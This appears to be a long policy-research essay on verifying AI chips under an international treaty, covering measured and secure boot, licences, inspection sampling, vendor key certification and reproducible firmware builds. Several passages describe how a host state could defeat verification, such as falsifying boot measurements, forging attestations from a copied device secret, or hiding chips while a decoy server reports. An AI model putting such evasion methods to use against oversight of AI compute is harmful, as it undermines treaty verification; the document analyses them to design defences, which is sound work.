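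Garrett judged that Intel's Boot Guard met all three conditions. Garrett found no sign in public documents that AMD's equivalent measured its policy first, but acknowledged that this could be wrong. Outside the Intel and AMD family of processors, Garrett found no general-purpose chips that qualified, and many vendors share the relevant documents only under confidentiality agreements. These judgements are more than three years old and don't cover AI chips, but a verifier could ask an AI chip vendor whether its chips meet the same three conditions.

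### The first code to measure

Measured boot has a similar gap. The registers protect measurements after they arrive, but the security hardware doesn't check whether they are accurate. In the toy example, suppose the host replaces the boot loader's measuring routine, and whatever runs before the boot loader fails to detect the change. The new routine loads the altered management firmware but sends 45 instead of 46. The register ends at 8, the log matches, and the hardware signs the result.

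Keylime's *Attestation Security*, the documentation for an open-source attestation tool, distinguishes the code that takes measurements from the component that certifies what it received. A TPM only certifies. It doesn't identify the program that sends it a measurement, so any program on the machine can add entries to the end of the record.

Each stage can measure the next, but no earlier stage can measure the first. Fedorkow and colleagues state that the verifier has to assume the first measurement is correct, and that if an attacker can corrupt it, none of the later ones can be trusted. The TPM's maker can't guarantee the first piece of code, which on network equipment is often in rewritable memory. The equipment's designers have to make that code unchangeable, allow only signed updates to it, or have other hardware check it.

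Google's Titan security chip takes the last approach. *Securing the Boot Process*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how Titan sits between the main processor and the memory that holds the processor's firmware. Titan keeps the rest of the machine from starting while it checks that firmware. Titan itself starts from code in its boot ROM, which must still be trusted, but that code is fixed and runs on a separate chip.

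If the first measuring code accepts signed updates, whoever holds the signing key can replace it with code that reports false hashes. Putting the measuring code in boot ROM prevents this, but a treaty verifier still has to trust that the vendor built the ROM as described.

### Does the log contain everything?

Replaying a log shows that it matches the register, but not that the start-up code measured everything it should have. Lacko and Švenda tested part of this problem in their September 2026 study, *TPMSpy*.

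The researchers ran operating systems in virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and connected each one to a software TPM. A program between the two recorded every command, so the researchers had an independent copy of the measurements to compare with the machine's own log. They mainly tested systemd, the software that starts services on most major versions of Linux, covering versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025. They started the test system 1,000 times for each version. They also examined Fedora, Ubuntu and Windows 11.

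In the basic setup, the main event log matched the recorded commands. But when the researchers switched on additional measurements, some went into the registers but not the main log. Linux's file-measuring system kept its entries in one separate file, and systemd's later services kept theirs in another. A verifier with only the main log could not reproduce the signed values and might wrongly reject the machine. To check those registers, it would need to know about the other files and request them too.

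The documentation also didn't fully match what the machines recorded. Version 245 made a measurement that the manual didn't mention until version 248, although the feature had existed since 2016. In a setup with disk encryption, Fedora 43 left out some measurements that the documentation had led the researchers to expect. These mismatches occurred without an attack, in open-source software that thousands of people use.

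A limit that matters more for a treaty is that *TPMSpy* can find a measurement missing from the log but not code that was never measured, because that code sends nothing to the TPM. An NVIDIA H100 has several internal processors, each with its own firmware. If the start-up code measured the firmware for all but one of them, the log would still replay perfectly and every listed hash could be acceptable. To rule this out, the verifier would have to study the start-up code and confirm that it measures every piece of code before running it. Lacko and Švenda suggest this kind of source code analysis as a next step for PCs, but a foreign government may not get the source code for proprietary AI chips.

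### What happens after start-up

A boot measurement describes the code that the chip loaded at start-up, but not how that code behaves afterwards. Suppose a chip starts on 1 March with accepted firmware, and on 2 March the host uses a bug in that firmware to change the counter in memory. If the verifier requests a report on 3 March, the report passes because the registers still contain the accepted hashes, the signature is valid and the nonce is new.

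The nonce proves only that the hardware signed the report recently. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values inside a report may be much older than its signature, and that a machine's state can change immediately after it signs. Fedorkow and colleagues do not cover continuous checking of running software in their guide, which they treat as a problem that many researchers are still working on.

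The verifier could ask for a restart before an important report, which would clear changes that exist only in working memory. But the host could use the same bug again once the chip was running. More frequent restarts would leave the host less time between them, but would interrupt training runs that last for months.

Even without an attack, the accepted firmware may undercount because its code contains a mistake or a deliberate flaw. *Securing the Boot Process* notes that attestation can reliably identify the software on a machine, but the verifier must judge whether that software is trustworthy.

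## Should a treaty chip block forbidden firmware or report it?

A chip that reports an unfamiliar firmware hash keeps running that firmware until somebody acts. A chip that checks signatures stops immediately, but whoever controls the approvals could also stop it when its owner has done nothing wrong. The same choice arises for other rules a treaty might put on chips, such as a limit on training. Of the eight existing proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches, and three include licences that a chip's firmware needs to keep the chip working.

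### The case for blocking

Reports deter a host state only if it minds being caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates covert attackers, who spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, from open attackers, who don't care who finds out. A covert attacker could become an open one if a war began, or if it thought one more training run would give it a decisive lead. Its rivals would then learn little from a report, but a working block would still stop the chips.

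Blocking also helps when chips disappear. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) series on guarantee processors describes a government that claims to have lost some chips but installs them in a hidden data centre. The claim is hard to disprove if some chips really do go missing. Chips that enforce a rule would still enforce it in the hidden data centre, whereas chips that only report would work normally there and the government would not pass on their reports.

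An agreement based on blocking is also harder to leave suddenly. If every chip blocks training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a state that wants to leave has to defeat the protection on thousands of chips or manufacture new ones, which gives other states time to react. Under a reporting agreement, the state can redirect its chips to forbidden work the same day. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could start a very fast and dangerous race.

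But a block needs a rule that the chip can apply by itself. Checking a signature is easy, and counting operations seems feasible. Recognising malicious use is much harder, because the same model can find flaws in a computer system for its defenders or its attackers, and the chip has no reliable way to distinguish the two.

### The case for reporting

Nuclear safeguards leave governments to respond to violations. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report to the agency's board, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors can't switch off a reactor. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation. An AI treaty could let inspectors presume the same when a chip stops sending reports.

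Reporting also needs less control over another state's machines than blocking does. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

A blocking system can help an attacker learn how to beat it. Petrie and Aarne consider a program that tries to detect forbidden training from patterns in a chip's activity. If the program blocks what it detects, an open attacker can keep adjusting the job until it runs. A covert attacker can't tell whether a disguise worked if the program only keeps records and its details are secret. Inspectors can also run an improved program on old records, so the disguise has to evade later versions too.

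Aarne and Petrie argue that reporting could make an agreement more stable. In their model, two rival blocs each decide whether to keep the agreement or secretly break it and race ahead. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning the race is worth W, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. An open race ends in catastrophe with probability c. If it doesn't, the first bloc to cheat wins with probability q. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

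W × (1 − c) × q < 1

With W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, q has to be below 0.74. If reports expose cheating quickly, the other bloc can respond at once and q stays close to 0.5. With blocking chips, a bloc that bypassed the restriction could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked, so q could be much higher.

The result depends heavily on the chosen values. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on q falls to 0.56, which leaves little room for slow detection. The model still shows that blocking can create a new danger, because a secret flaw in the block gives one side an advantage that a flaw in a reporting system would not.

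### Tamper evidence and self-disabling hardware

The kind of enclosure the chip needs depends on whether a claim is about past or future use, a distinction Petrie and Aarne make. Suppose engineers at the data centre open an enclosure in June and disable the operation counter, and an inspector finds the damage in September. The inspector can reject the chip's reports since the last clean inspection and keep the earlier ones. That is enough for claims about past use, provided the host can't secretly tamper with many chips.

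A seal alone can't enforce a promise about next year's training, because the chip still runs after the seal is broken. The host can disable the counter and immediately break the promise. To make the promise binding, the hardware must disable the chip before anyone can reach the protected parts.

One design surrounds the chip with a mesh of fine conductors, whose electrical properties change if someone cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. If the sensors detect a break, capacitors can release enough voltage to destroy the chip's circuits. Manufacturers could add this to existing chip designs. An alternative uses antifuses, tiny elements that permanently start conducting when exposed to a high voltage, but designers would have to build thousands or millions of them into the chip from the start.

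IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a three-year research programme of about $30 million to develop a guarantee processor with an enclosure that wipes its secrets and disables the chip. The enclosure may be the hardest part. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current ones, though they find the cost per chip hard to estimate. This is a bigger problem for blocking than for reporting, because an open attacker only has to get inside, while a covert attacker has to get inside many chips without leaving marks that an inspector might find.

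Petrie and Aarne point out that voluntary firmware updates are enough for attestation, because each report identifies the rules the chip is using. If the treaty parties agree on version 9 of the counting program and a chip is still running version 8, the inspectors can see this and object. But a chip can't enforce version 9 if the host doesn't install it, so enforcement needs some way to make the host update.

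### The cost of mistakes

Suppose one chip in 1,000 fails its check each week for an innocent reason, such as an incomplete event log. In a data centre with 20,000 chips, that is 20 failures a week. Reporting would give inspectors 20 cases to investigate, while blocking would stop 20 chips. Because the chips in a large training run depend on each other, a few stopped chips can hold up thousands.

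An error that affects every chip, such as a mistake in the list of accepted versions, could halt a whole data centre. If the data centre has 20,000 chips that each cost $30,000 and last four years, every idle day wastes about $410,000 in hardware alone. With self-disabling enclosures, mistakes are permanent. If one in 1,000 enclosures triggered by accident each year, the data centre would lose 20 chips a year, worth $600,000 in total.

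A false alarm leaves the chips running but can start a dispute between governments. The host may be unable to prove its innocence without revealing what the chips were doing, which could be a commercial or military secret. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead show that a different, harmless job causes the same alarm. In normal times, a false alarm probably does less harm than wrongly blocking a chip, because governments can investigate before they respond. But during a crisis, a false alarm could persuade a rival to abandon the agreement.

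### The fear of remote shutdown

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA denied the allegation, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A Chinese buyer can do little to check this because NVIDIA publishes so little about its firmware.

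The Chip Security Act, the main US proposal for tracking chips, is meant to stop smuggling. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the version introduced in May 2025 required advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. These requirements are mostly forms of detection, and they concern a chip's location rather than its firmware.

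The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes means only that the bill does not require them, so a vendor could still add one. Critics also object to the tracking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks would make the chips less secure.

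The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, senators were expected to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet them. Congress was still negotiating in mid-November and planned to release the final text in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

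Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling. It had passed the Senate by May, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

A promise to use a chip only for reporting may not reassure the host, because a vendor that can sign a reporting program can also sign one that turns the chip off. The host has some protection if it can decline an update until its own experts have examined it, but it loses that protection if the treaty forces updates.

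### Licences that lapse

A treaty can use reports as a basis for blocking by requiring compliance-locked chips, which stop or slow down unless they have recent proof of compliance. These chips can use licences. O'Gara and colleagues describe three parts: a signed licence that allows a certain amount of computing, a meter that tracks how much the chip has used, and a mechanism that limits the chip when the allowance runs out. They call secure boot an extreme version of the limiting mechanism.

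Suppose each chip in the data centre needs a new licence every 30 days. The chip sends its measurements and operation count to the verifier, which signs a licence only if it accepts them. The licence includes the chip's identity number, so the host can't use the licence on another chip, and a serial number, so the host can't use it twice. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the host can't alter, much as secure boot does.

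The licence can also force updates. Petrie and Aarne's licence specifies a minimum firmware version, and a chip with older firmware stops working. The host can deliver licences by any route, including a one-way link that lets data into the building but not out, so the chips don't need an internet connection.

Shorter licences make new rules take effect sooner, but they mean more work and more chances for an administrative error to stop the chips. With a three-month licence, the host could ignore an update for up to 90 days, long enough for the data centre to perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The chip also needs a reliable way to measure time. If the chip counts its own clock cycles instead, the host can leave it idle and save up the allowance for later.

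Measured boot alone can't enforce licences, because the code that checks the licence runs on the host's chip, and altered firmware could ignore the expiry date. Something on the chip, normally secure boot, has to keep the host from replacing that code.

Whoever issues licences can shut down a data centre by refusing to renew them. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped. But if the host state is one of them, it can license its own chips, and the licence requirement no longer restrains it. The parties could reduce the harm from a refusal by letting unlicensed chips keep running at a lower speed. Petrie and Aarne note that this speed is hard to choose, because a high one weakens the rule and a very low one is almost a shutdown.

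### Keys only for accepted chips

The verifier can also withhold something the chip needs. Suppose a model's weights are encrypted, and a key server outside the host's control holds the key. The exchange would work as follows:

1. The chip sends the server a fresh attestation with its measurements and a public key.
2. The server checks that the measurements match an accepted build and that the public key belongs to that chip.
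3. If they do, the server encrypts the model's key with the chip's public key and sends it back.
4. The chip decrypts the model's key and loads the weights.

If a server withholds the model's decryption key from a chip with altered firmware, the chip can still start but can't read the model. This can work without secure boot because the server controls whether the key is sent, and altered firmware can't calculate a key that the chip never received.

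Aarne and Petrie similarly propose that chips used for AI development refuse to send advanced models to any chip that can't prove its firmware is recent enough. Petrie and Aarne apply the idea to the connections between chips. Before a job starts, each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority to send data to a list of other chips. The authority returns the public keys of the chips it approves. The processor then encrypts its data so that only those chips can read it.

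Withholding a key works only if the host doesn't already have what the key protects. A host that trains a new model on its own data doesn't need the verifier's key, unless the hardware also controls the connections between its chips. The server can't take back a key it has released. If the host later exploits a bug, it may be able to copy the key or the decrypted model.

### How many chips must inspectors check?

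Every chip can send reports remotely, but inspectors have to visit the data centre to look for physical tampering, and they can't examine all 20,000 chips. Suppose the host has altered a fraction p of them. A random inspection misses the altered chips with probability 1 − p, and k inspections all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. If an inspection always reveals an altered chip, the chance of finding at least one is therefore

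1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the chips are altered, the chance that 300 inspections find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The number of inspections needed depends mainly on the fraction of chips altered, so 300 would give almost the same chance in a data centre with 200,000 chips.

| Share of chips altered | Altered chips out of 20,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
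| 40% | 8,000 | 6 |
| 9% | 1,800 | 32 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 |
| 0.05% | 10 | about 6,000 |

A host that wants to hide a large training run has to alter many chips. To conceal 10²⁶ operations within a year, it would need about 8,000 chips that reported none of their work, and six random inspections would probably expose it. A run 10% over the limit would look legal if the host hid about 9% of its operations. Ten altered chips are much harder to find, but they would take almost 800 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

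Real inspections will miss some tampering. If an inspection detects an altered chip only half the time, inspectors who check 300 chips in a data centre where 1% are altered have a 78% chance of finding at least one, and they need to check about 600 to get back to 95%. Inspectors also have to choose the chips themselves and give little notice. Rehman criticises the March version of the Chip Security Act because it allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, which could give a smuggler time to move the evidence.

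Aarne and Petrie use the same formula for checks at the factory. If inspectors test one in every 1,000 finished chips and an attacker has slipped in 1,000 bad ones, they have a 63% chance of testing at least one. (Their footnote mistakenly calls this the chance of testing none.)

### How quickly must a report arrive?

Reporting can prevent harm only if governments can receive the next report, investigate and respond before the violation is complete.

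The data centre with 20,000 chips takes about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the host installs altered firmware on the first day, a weekly report reveals it by day 7. Governments could spend 30 days investigating and another 60 negotiating, and still have more than a month before the run reached the limit. A data centre with 200,000 of these chips would reach the limit in about two weeks. Monthly reports might arrive after the run had finished, and even daily reports would leave little time for diplomacy.

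Blocking is more useful against faster violations, such as copying a finished model out of a data centre. This could take only hours, and Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker may need to compromise only one chip to do it. Random inspections are unlikely to find that chip in time, and no later penalty can recover the copied model. One way to block the copying is to keep the weights encrypted and release the key only to accepted chips.

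Aarne and Petrie also considered whether a state could gain a decisive advantage before its rivals could respond to a report. If reporting were almost immediate, the state would have only hours to gain that advantage, and in April 2025 they thought this implausible. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so treaty negotiators would need to reconsider that judgement before relying on reports alone.

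## Who vouches for the chip that sends the report?

Measured boot lets each state check firmware against its own list of acceptable hashes, but the list is useful only if a real chip recorded the hash in the report. To establish that, the verifier relies on an endorsement, a certificate stating that the key that signed the report belongs to a genuine chip. The endorsement normally comes from the chip's vendor, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains, so the verifier usually still has to trust the vendor. A dishonest vendor could issue an endorsement for a key that isn't in a chip at all.

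Security engineers know about this dependence and usually accept it. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that the system for certifying hardware is secure. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential audits of AI models, calls trust in the processor vendor "unavoidable", but adds that the vendor's lowest-level firmware is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't use it to target one of them. That should reassure an auditor who distrusts the cloud company, but not a state that distrusts the vendor. In May 2026, the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on verifying AI development. Their summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), notes that confidential computing requires trust in the hardware's designer and manufacturer, and in how they manage their keys.

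### From device secret to certificate

A typical chip gets its identity in four steps:

1. The factory stores a random device secret in the chip's fuses.
2. The chip computes a pair of keys from the secret and keeps the private key inside.
3. The factory reads out a certificate request, which contains the public key, and sends it to the vendor's certificate authority, the system that issues certificates.
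4. The certificate authority signs a certificate for that public key.

The certificate authority usually has several levels. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of confidential computing, describes three. AMD keeps a root key in specially protected hardware and uses it only to sign one key for each processor family. The family key signs a certificate for each chip's own key, which signs the reports. A verifier with AMD's public root key can check all of these signatures. NVIDIA's H100 also relies on keys fused into the chip at manufacture, according to Ansari.

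### Copied secrets and false requests

Anyone who sees the device secret in step 1 can compute the same private key as the chip. Richardson (2026), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, distinguishes three ways to create a device's key:

- The chip generates the key itself, so the private key never has to leave it.
- The factory generates the key and loads it into the chip, which means that staff or an intruder in the factory's computers could copy it.
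- The chip's supplier installs a secret seed and gives a copy to the manufacturer of the finished device. Both the device and the manufacturer then compute the same key from the seed.

In the seed method, the manufacturer is supposed to destroy its copy of the private key after certifying the public one. Richardson notes that seeds often travel between companies by courier, and that TPM makers can use this method for the keys that identify their chips.

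An outsider can't check whether a company has destroyed a secret. On a support page last reviewed in July 2024, Intel says that it removes all traces of one root key, the Root Seal Key, after burning it into a processor's fuses. But heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that, according to older documentation, Intel stores a copy of a second root key, the Root Provisioning Key. The key that Intel certifies for attestation depends on this second key. A company can have good operational reasons for keeping such a copy, but anyone who obtains it is closer to being able to impersonate the chip.

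The certificate request is another weak point. An intruder on the connection between the factory's test equipment and the certificate authority could replace a chip's request with one for the intruder's own key, which the vendor would then unknowingly certify. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require an unbroken chain of custody for the public key, even when the private key never leaves the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, acknowledges that its first version was open to this attack. The second version protects the request against alteration. The specification leaves the security of the factory to each vendor.

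None of these protections restrains the vendor. A public key looks the same whether its private key is in a chip's fuses or in a file on a laptop, and the certificate authority will sign whatever its operators tell it to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, points out that the design of attestation does not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations for a fake device.

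### How one key could deceive a verifier

Suppose the host state has a copy of the device secret from one of its 20,000 chips. The chip is running the altered firmware from the toy example, so its register holds 18 instead of 8. When the verifier's nonce arrives, an ordinary server answers in place of the chip. It writes a report with the value 8 and the nonce, attaches a log listing 12, 45 and 7, and signs the report with a key computed from the copied secret. The signature is valid, the nonce is new, the log replays to 8, and every hash is on the verifier's list.

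DICE doesn't prevent this, although it builds the firmware's hash into the chip's keys. The hash of the accepted code isn't secret, so anyone who has the device secret can calculate every later secret that the accepted firmware would have received. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a related problem, in which researchers extracted the root seed behind a chip's attestation key from one generation of AMD processors. The seed was enough to forge reports for any firmware version.

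If the chip also has secure boot, the host still needs a way to make it run the altered firmware. A state that controls the vendor could get both the firmware signature and the device secret from the same company.

Software that has the right keys can also send reports for chips that are somewhere else. The host could move 8,000 of its 20,000 chips to a hidden data centre, where they could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, and leave a server at the declared site to send 8,000 clean reports. Inspectors would discover the move if they counted the chips, and a power meter might also reveal it. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly concludes that, for states with large resources, attestations from a data centre that the adversary controls are probably not enough on their own.

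The host could also be falsely accused. If an American vendor kept the secrets of chips it sold to China, the US government could use one of those secrets to sign a report showing forbidden firmware, then present the report as proof of a violation. China would have no cryptographic way to show that the report was false.

### The firmware signer and the identity certifier

The same vendor often signs a chip's firmware and certifies its identity, but the two powers allow different kinds of cheating.

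| Who | What they can forge | How many devices | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the firmware signing key | Approval for any firmware | Every chip that accepts the key | The firmware's true hash in each report, if the measuring code is sound |
| Holder of one copied device secret | Reports with any hash, in that chip's name | One | Nothing in the report itself |
| Holder of the certifying key | Certificates for keys outside any chip | No limit | An extra certificate, if the verifier can recognise it |

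The host has more to fear from the firmware signer, who could send it harmful code, than from the identity certifier, since a false certificate can't make the host's chips run anything. For the verifier, the identity certifier is the greater risk, because measured boot can reveal unexpected firmware but not a report that never came from a chip.

A stolen key compromises only one chip if the verifier checks which chip sent each report. *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* (2022) describes an attack on an earlier AMD system in which a private key taken from any one machine was enough to produce false reports. An inspector should therefore keep a list of all 20,000 chip identities and require a separate report from each chip, so that one stolen key can't be used to fake reports for the whole data centre.

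A leak of the certifying key is much worse. Richardson notes that a certificate authority tricked into signing one bad certificate can revoke it, but that a thief with the authority's private key can impersonate any device. The thief may also be able to revoke the identities of genuine devices, which could make thousands of them fail their checks at once during a crisis.

A government may be able to force a cloud provider to install compromised software, without having to steal anything. The Trusted Computing Group considers this case and concludes that customers learn nothing useful from an unexplained hash. It recommends audits and public copies of the software so that people can find out what the hash represents. These measures reveal what the software contains, but they don't address forged reports, which can contain the hash of software that has passed every audit.

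The Trusted Computing Group also says that customers are safer from collusion when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, but that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. That separation helps less under a treaty, where one government may direct both. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer who works with confidential computing, suggests that a US national security letter could make Intel or AMD hand over the keys of individual processors, though it calls this speculative. These letters demand records and can forbid the recipient to reveal the demand. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023.

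### Generating secrets on the chip

The simplest remedy for copied secrets is to have each chip generate its own secret, so that the factory has no list of secrets to steal.

The weakness is the random number generator. Richardson warns that there may be no way to verify a device's generator, and cites a survey of public keys that revealed a faulty one and allowed attackers to recover private keys. A dishonest vendor could deliberately build in a similar flaw with a hidden circuit. If the generator calculated each chip's "random" secret from its serial number and a master key, the secrets would look random to everyone except the vendor.

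CHIPS Alliance also allows the chip to combine its own random number with a value supplied during manufacture. A treaty could have the rival state supply that value. Even a vendor that had rigged the generator would then need the rival state's value to calculate the secret. But the value would pass through the vendor's factory, so the rival state would have to protect it there.

Generating keys on the chip makes genuine keys harder to copy, but the vendor is still the only certifying authority and can still certify a false key.

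### Adding a secret after delivery

Caliptra has two 16-byte slots in which a chip's owner can permanently store new random values. After the next restart, the chip computes a new identity key from these values and the original device secret. Someone who copied the device secret at the factory can't calculate the new key.

The chip uses its old identity to certify this new key, but an attacker with the device secret can use that identity to certify a false key. CHIPS Alliance therefore says that the owner must not rely on the old identity alone when first recording the key, and needs an enrolment process that a remote attacker can't interfere with. Once the new key is recorded, the owner should reject any other key that the old identity certifies.

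This feature is meant for a buyer who doesn't fully trust the supply chain. Under a treaty, the buyer is the host state. If the host chose both values and had the device secret, it could calculate the new key and forge its own reports. Instead, the two states could each fill one slot. Even with the device secret and its own value, either state would have to guess the other's 128 bits. Each would need to enter its value without the other recording it, and the protection would end if someone extracted the values from the delivered chip.

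### Enrolment with both sides present

A new secret is most useful if representatives of both states watch the chip produce its new public key. They could enrol the chips as follows:

1. Both sides bring a chip to equipment that they have inspected together and disconnected from any network.
2. Each side enters its secret value, and the chip restarts.
3. The chip outputs its new public key, and both sides record it with the chip's serial number.
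4. Both sides sign the completed list and keep a copy.

From then on, the verifier accepts reports only from keys on the list and ignores any other certificate from the vendor. Of all the remedies, this one most clearly takes the certifying power away from a single authority. A false key would need both states' approval, and a copied factory secret would not be enough to calculate a genuine key.

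Enrolling the chips seems manageable. At five minutes per chip, 20,000 chips would take about 1,670 hours, or 21 eight-hour days with ten stations working in parallel. Every replacement chip would also need enrolment.

Even if the states watch a key come out of a chip, the vendor could have designed the chip to leak the new secret or ignore the values that the states entered. Joint enrolment therefore removes the vendor's role as certifier, but the states still have to trust the vendor's design. Joint enrolment also requires a chip that accepts new secrets. If a chip has only the secret it received at the factory, the witnesses may be recording a key that the vendor already has.

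### A second certificate

A less demanding option is for both the vendor and another organisation to certify the chip. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a system in which the organisation that runs a machine signs its processor's identity number. The verifier checks the vendor's certificate as usual, then confirms that the same number appears in the organisation's certificate. The second check adds about 5 milliseconds, and the organisation can withdraw its certificate without waiting for the vendor.

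Intel has a similar scheme for its processors, while AMD offers cloud companies an attestation key that AMD certifies. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines the chip maker's root of trust with one from the data centre's owner, such as a TPM. All these systems are meant to show that a machine is in a well-guarded building, and they still depend on the chip vendor's certificate.

Sakurai's design would need to change for a treaty. The organisation signs the processor's identity number rather than its attestation key, because the key changes with every security update and would need a new certificate each time. If the vendor secretly certified a false key under the same identity number, the organisation's certificate would still match. Under a treaty, the second body would have to certify the key itself, and the verifier would have to require both certificates, because accepting either one alone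 would give an attacker a second certifier to target.

### Public registers

A public register of device keys could expose false certificates. If a vendor says it has made 20,000 chips but the register lists 20,500 keys, the vendor has to explain the other 500. Two keys for one serial number would also look suspicious. The verifier has to reject every key that isn't on the register, because otherwise the vendor could leave the false ones out.

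The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, is building a register that links processor identities to physical locations. Sakurai reports that the alliance's members must witness a machine in person and that each addition to the register needs a majority vote. But according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, only the checks by human witnesses are in use so far, and the public can't yet search the register.

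If the vendor runs the register alone, it is still the only certifying authority, though its false certificates are easier to find. If several states have to approve each entry, they share that authority. Neither kind of register shows whether a chip's secret has been copied, because the copy produces the same public key as the genuine chip.

### Physical sampling

Inspectors could also pick chips at random and compare their circuits with a published design, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for the guarantee processor. This could help confirm that the random number generator and the slots for new secrets work as the vendor claims. But Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design code as an open research problem, and a complex AI chip would be much harder to check than a small guarantee processor.

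Sampling alone leaves the vendor in charge, because the vendor still issues the certificates. It also can't show whether the vendor kept a copy of a secret, since the copy would be in the vendor's records and leave no mark on the chip. Sampling is mainly useful for supporting joint enrolment, where the states need evidence that the chip uses the secrets they gave it.

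## Can a reported hash be matched to source code both sides have read?

Even if both states trust the key that signed a report, they must still decide whether the hash in it belongs to acceptable firmware. They can do this without a common signer if the firmware's source code, the text that programmers write, is public and its build is reproducible. A build turns source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the chip runs. A build is reproducible if everyone who starts from the same source code gets the same binary, bit for bit.

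Suppose a vendor publishes the source code for version 8 of its management firmware. American and Chinese experts read it separately, compile it on their own computers and hash the result. If both get 45, the value from the toy example, each state adds 45 to its own list of reference values. When a chip later reports 45, each state can match it to code its own experts have read. If the Chinese experts object to version 9, China leaves its hash off the Chinese list, and neither the vendor nor the US government can add it.

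This is the strongest argument for using measured boot in a treaty. If the chip also has secure boot, the vendor still has to sign version 8. But no single organisation decides which firmware counts as acceptable.

A reported hash can be matched to source code only if the build is reproducible. A talk at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference, pointed out that without a reproducible build, any software vendor the verifier trusts could supply the hash of a malicious binary as a reference value. The verifier could confirm who sent the hash but not what the code does. If one state compiled the firmware for everyone, the other would have to trust that state instead of the vendor.

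Publishing only the binary helps a little. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) notes that the verifier can then compute the hash itself, but its experts would have to work out what the machine instructions do. If the vendor keeps both the source code and the binary secret, the verifier learns only that software with a certain hash is running.

### Why honest builds can differ

Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different binaries. The compiler may insert the build time or the name of the source folder, and different computers may process the files in a different order. The hashes then differ too, and comparing them can't show whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or code that someone secretly added.

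Open-source PC firmware has this problem too. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification*, a guide for users of its firmware, gives an example in which the published hash of a laptop image doesn't match the hash of the rebuilt image. The user then needs a special tool to compare the two files and find out why they differ. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible Coreboot* describes an automated test that builds each image of coreboot, another open-source firmware, twice under slightly different conditions. Both builds use the same compiler and related tools, so a match is weaker evidence than a match between builds by two states that set up their computers independently.

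A vendor can make low-level code reproducible. Intel's *tdx-module*, for example, is the published source code for a component that isolates virtual machines on Intel's server processors. Intel says that users who follow its build instructions exactly can produce a binary identical to the official release.

Only the vendor can sign the code, so if the chip's measurement includes the signature, outsiders cannot reproduce that measurement from source code alone. A treaty chip should therefore measure the code without its signature.

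### How often outsiders succeed

*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) tested how often outsiders can reproduce software that relies on attestation. It examined 115 deployments of enclave software, which runs in a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. Users are meant to check the software's hash before trusting it with their data, so its developers have an unusually good reason to make their builds reproducible.

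Of the 115 deployments, 88 lacked source code, a reference value to compare with, or both. The researchers tried to build the other 27 and succeeded with 25. They reproduced the expected measurement for seven using only public documentation and for three more with the developers' help, a total of ten out of 115, or about 9%.

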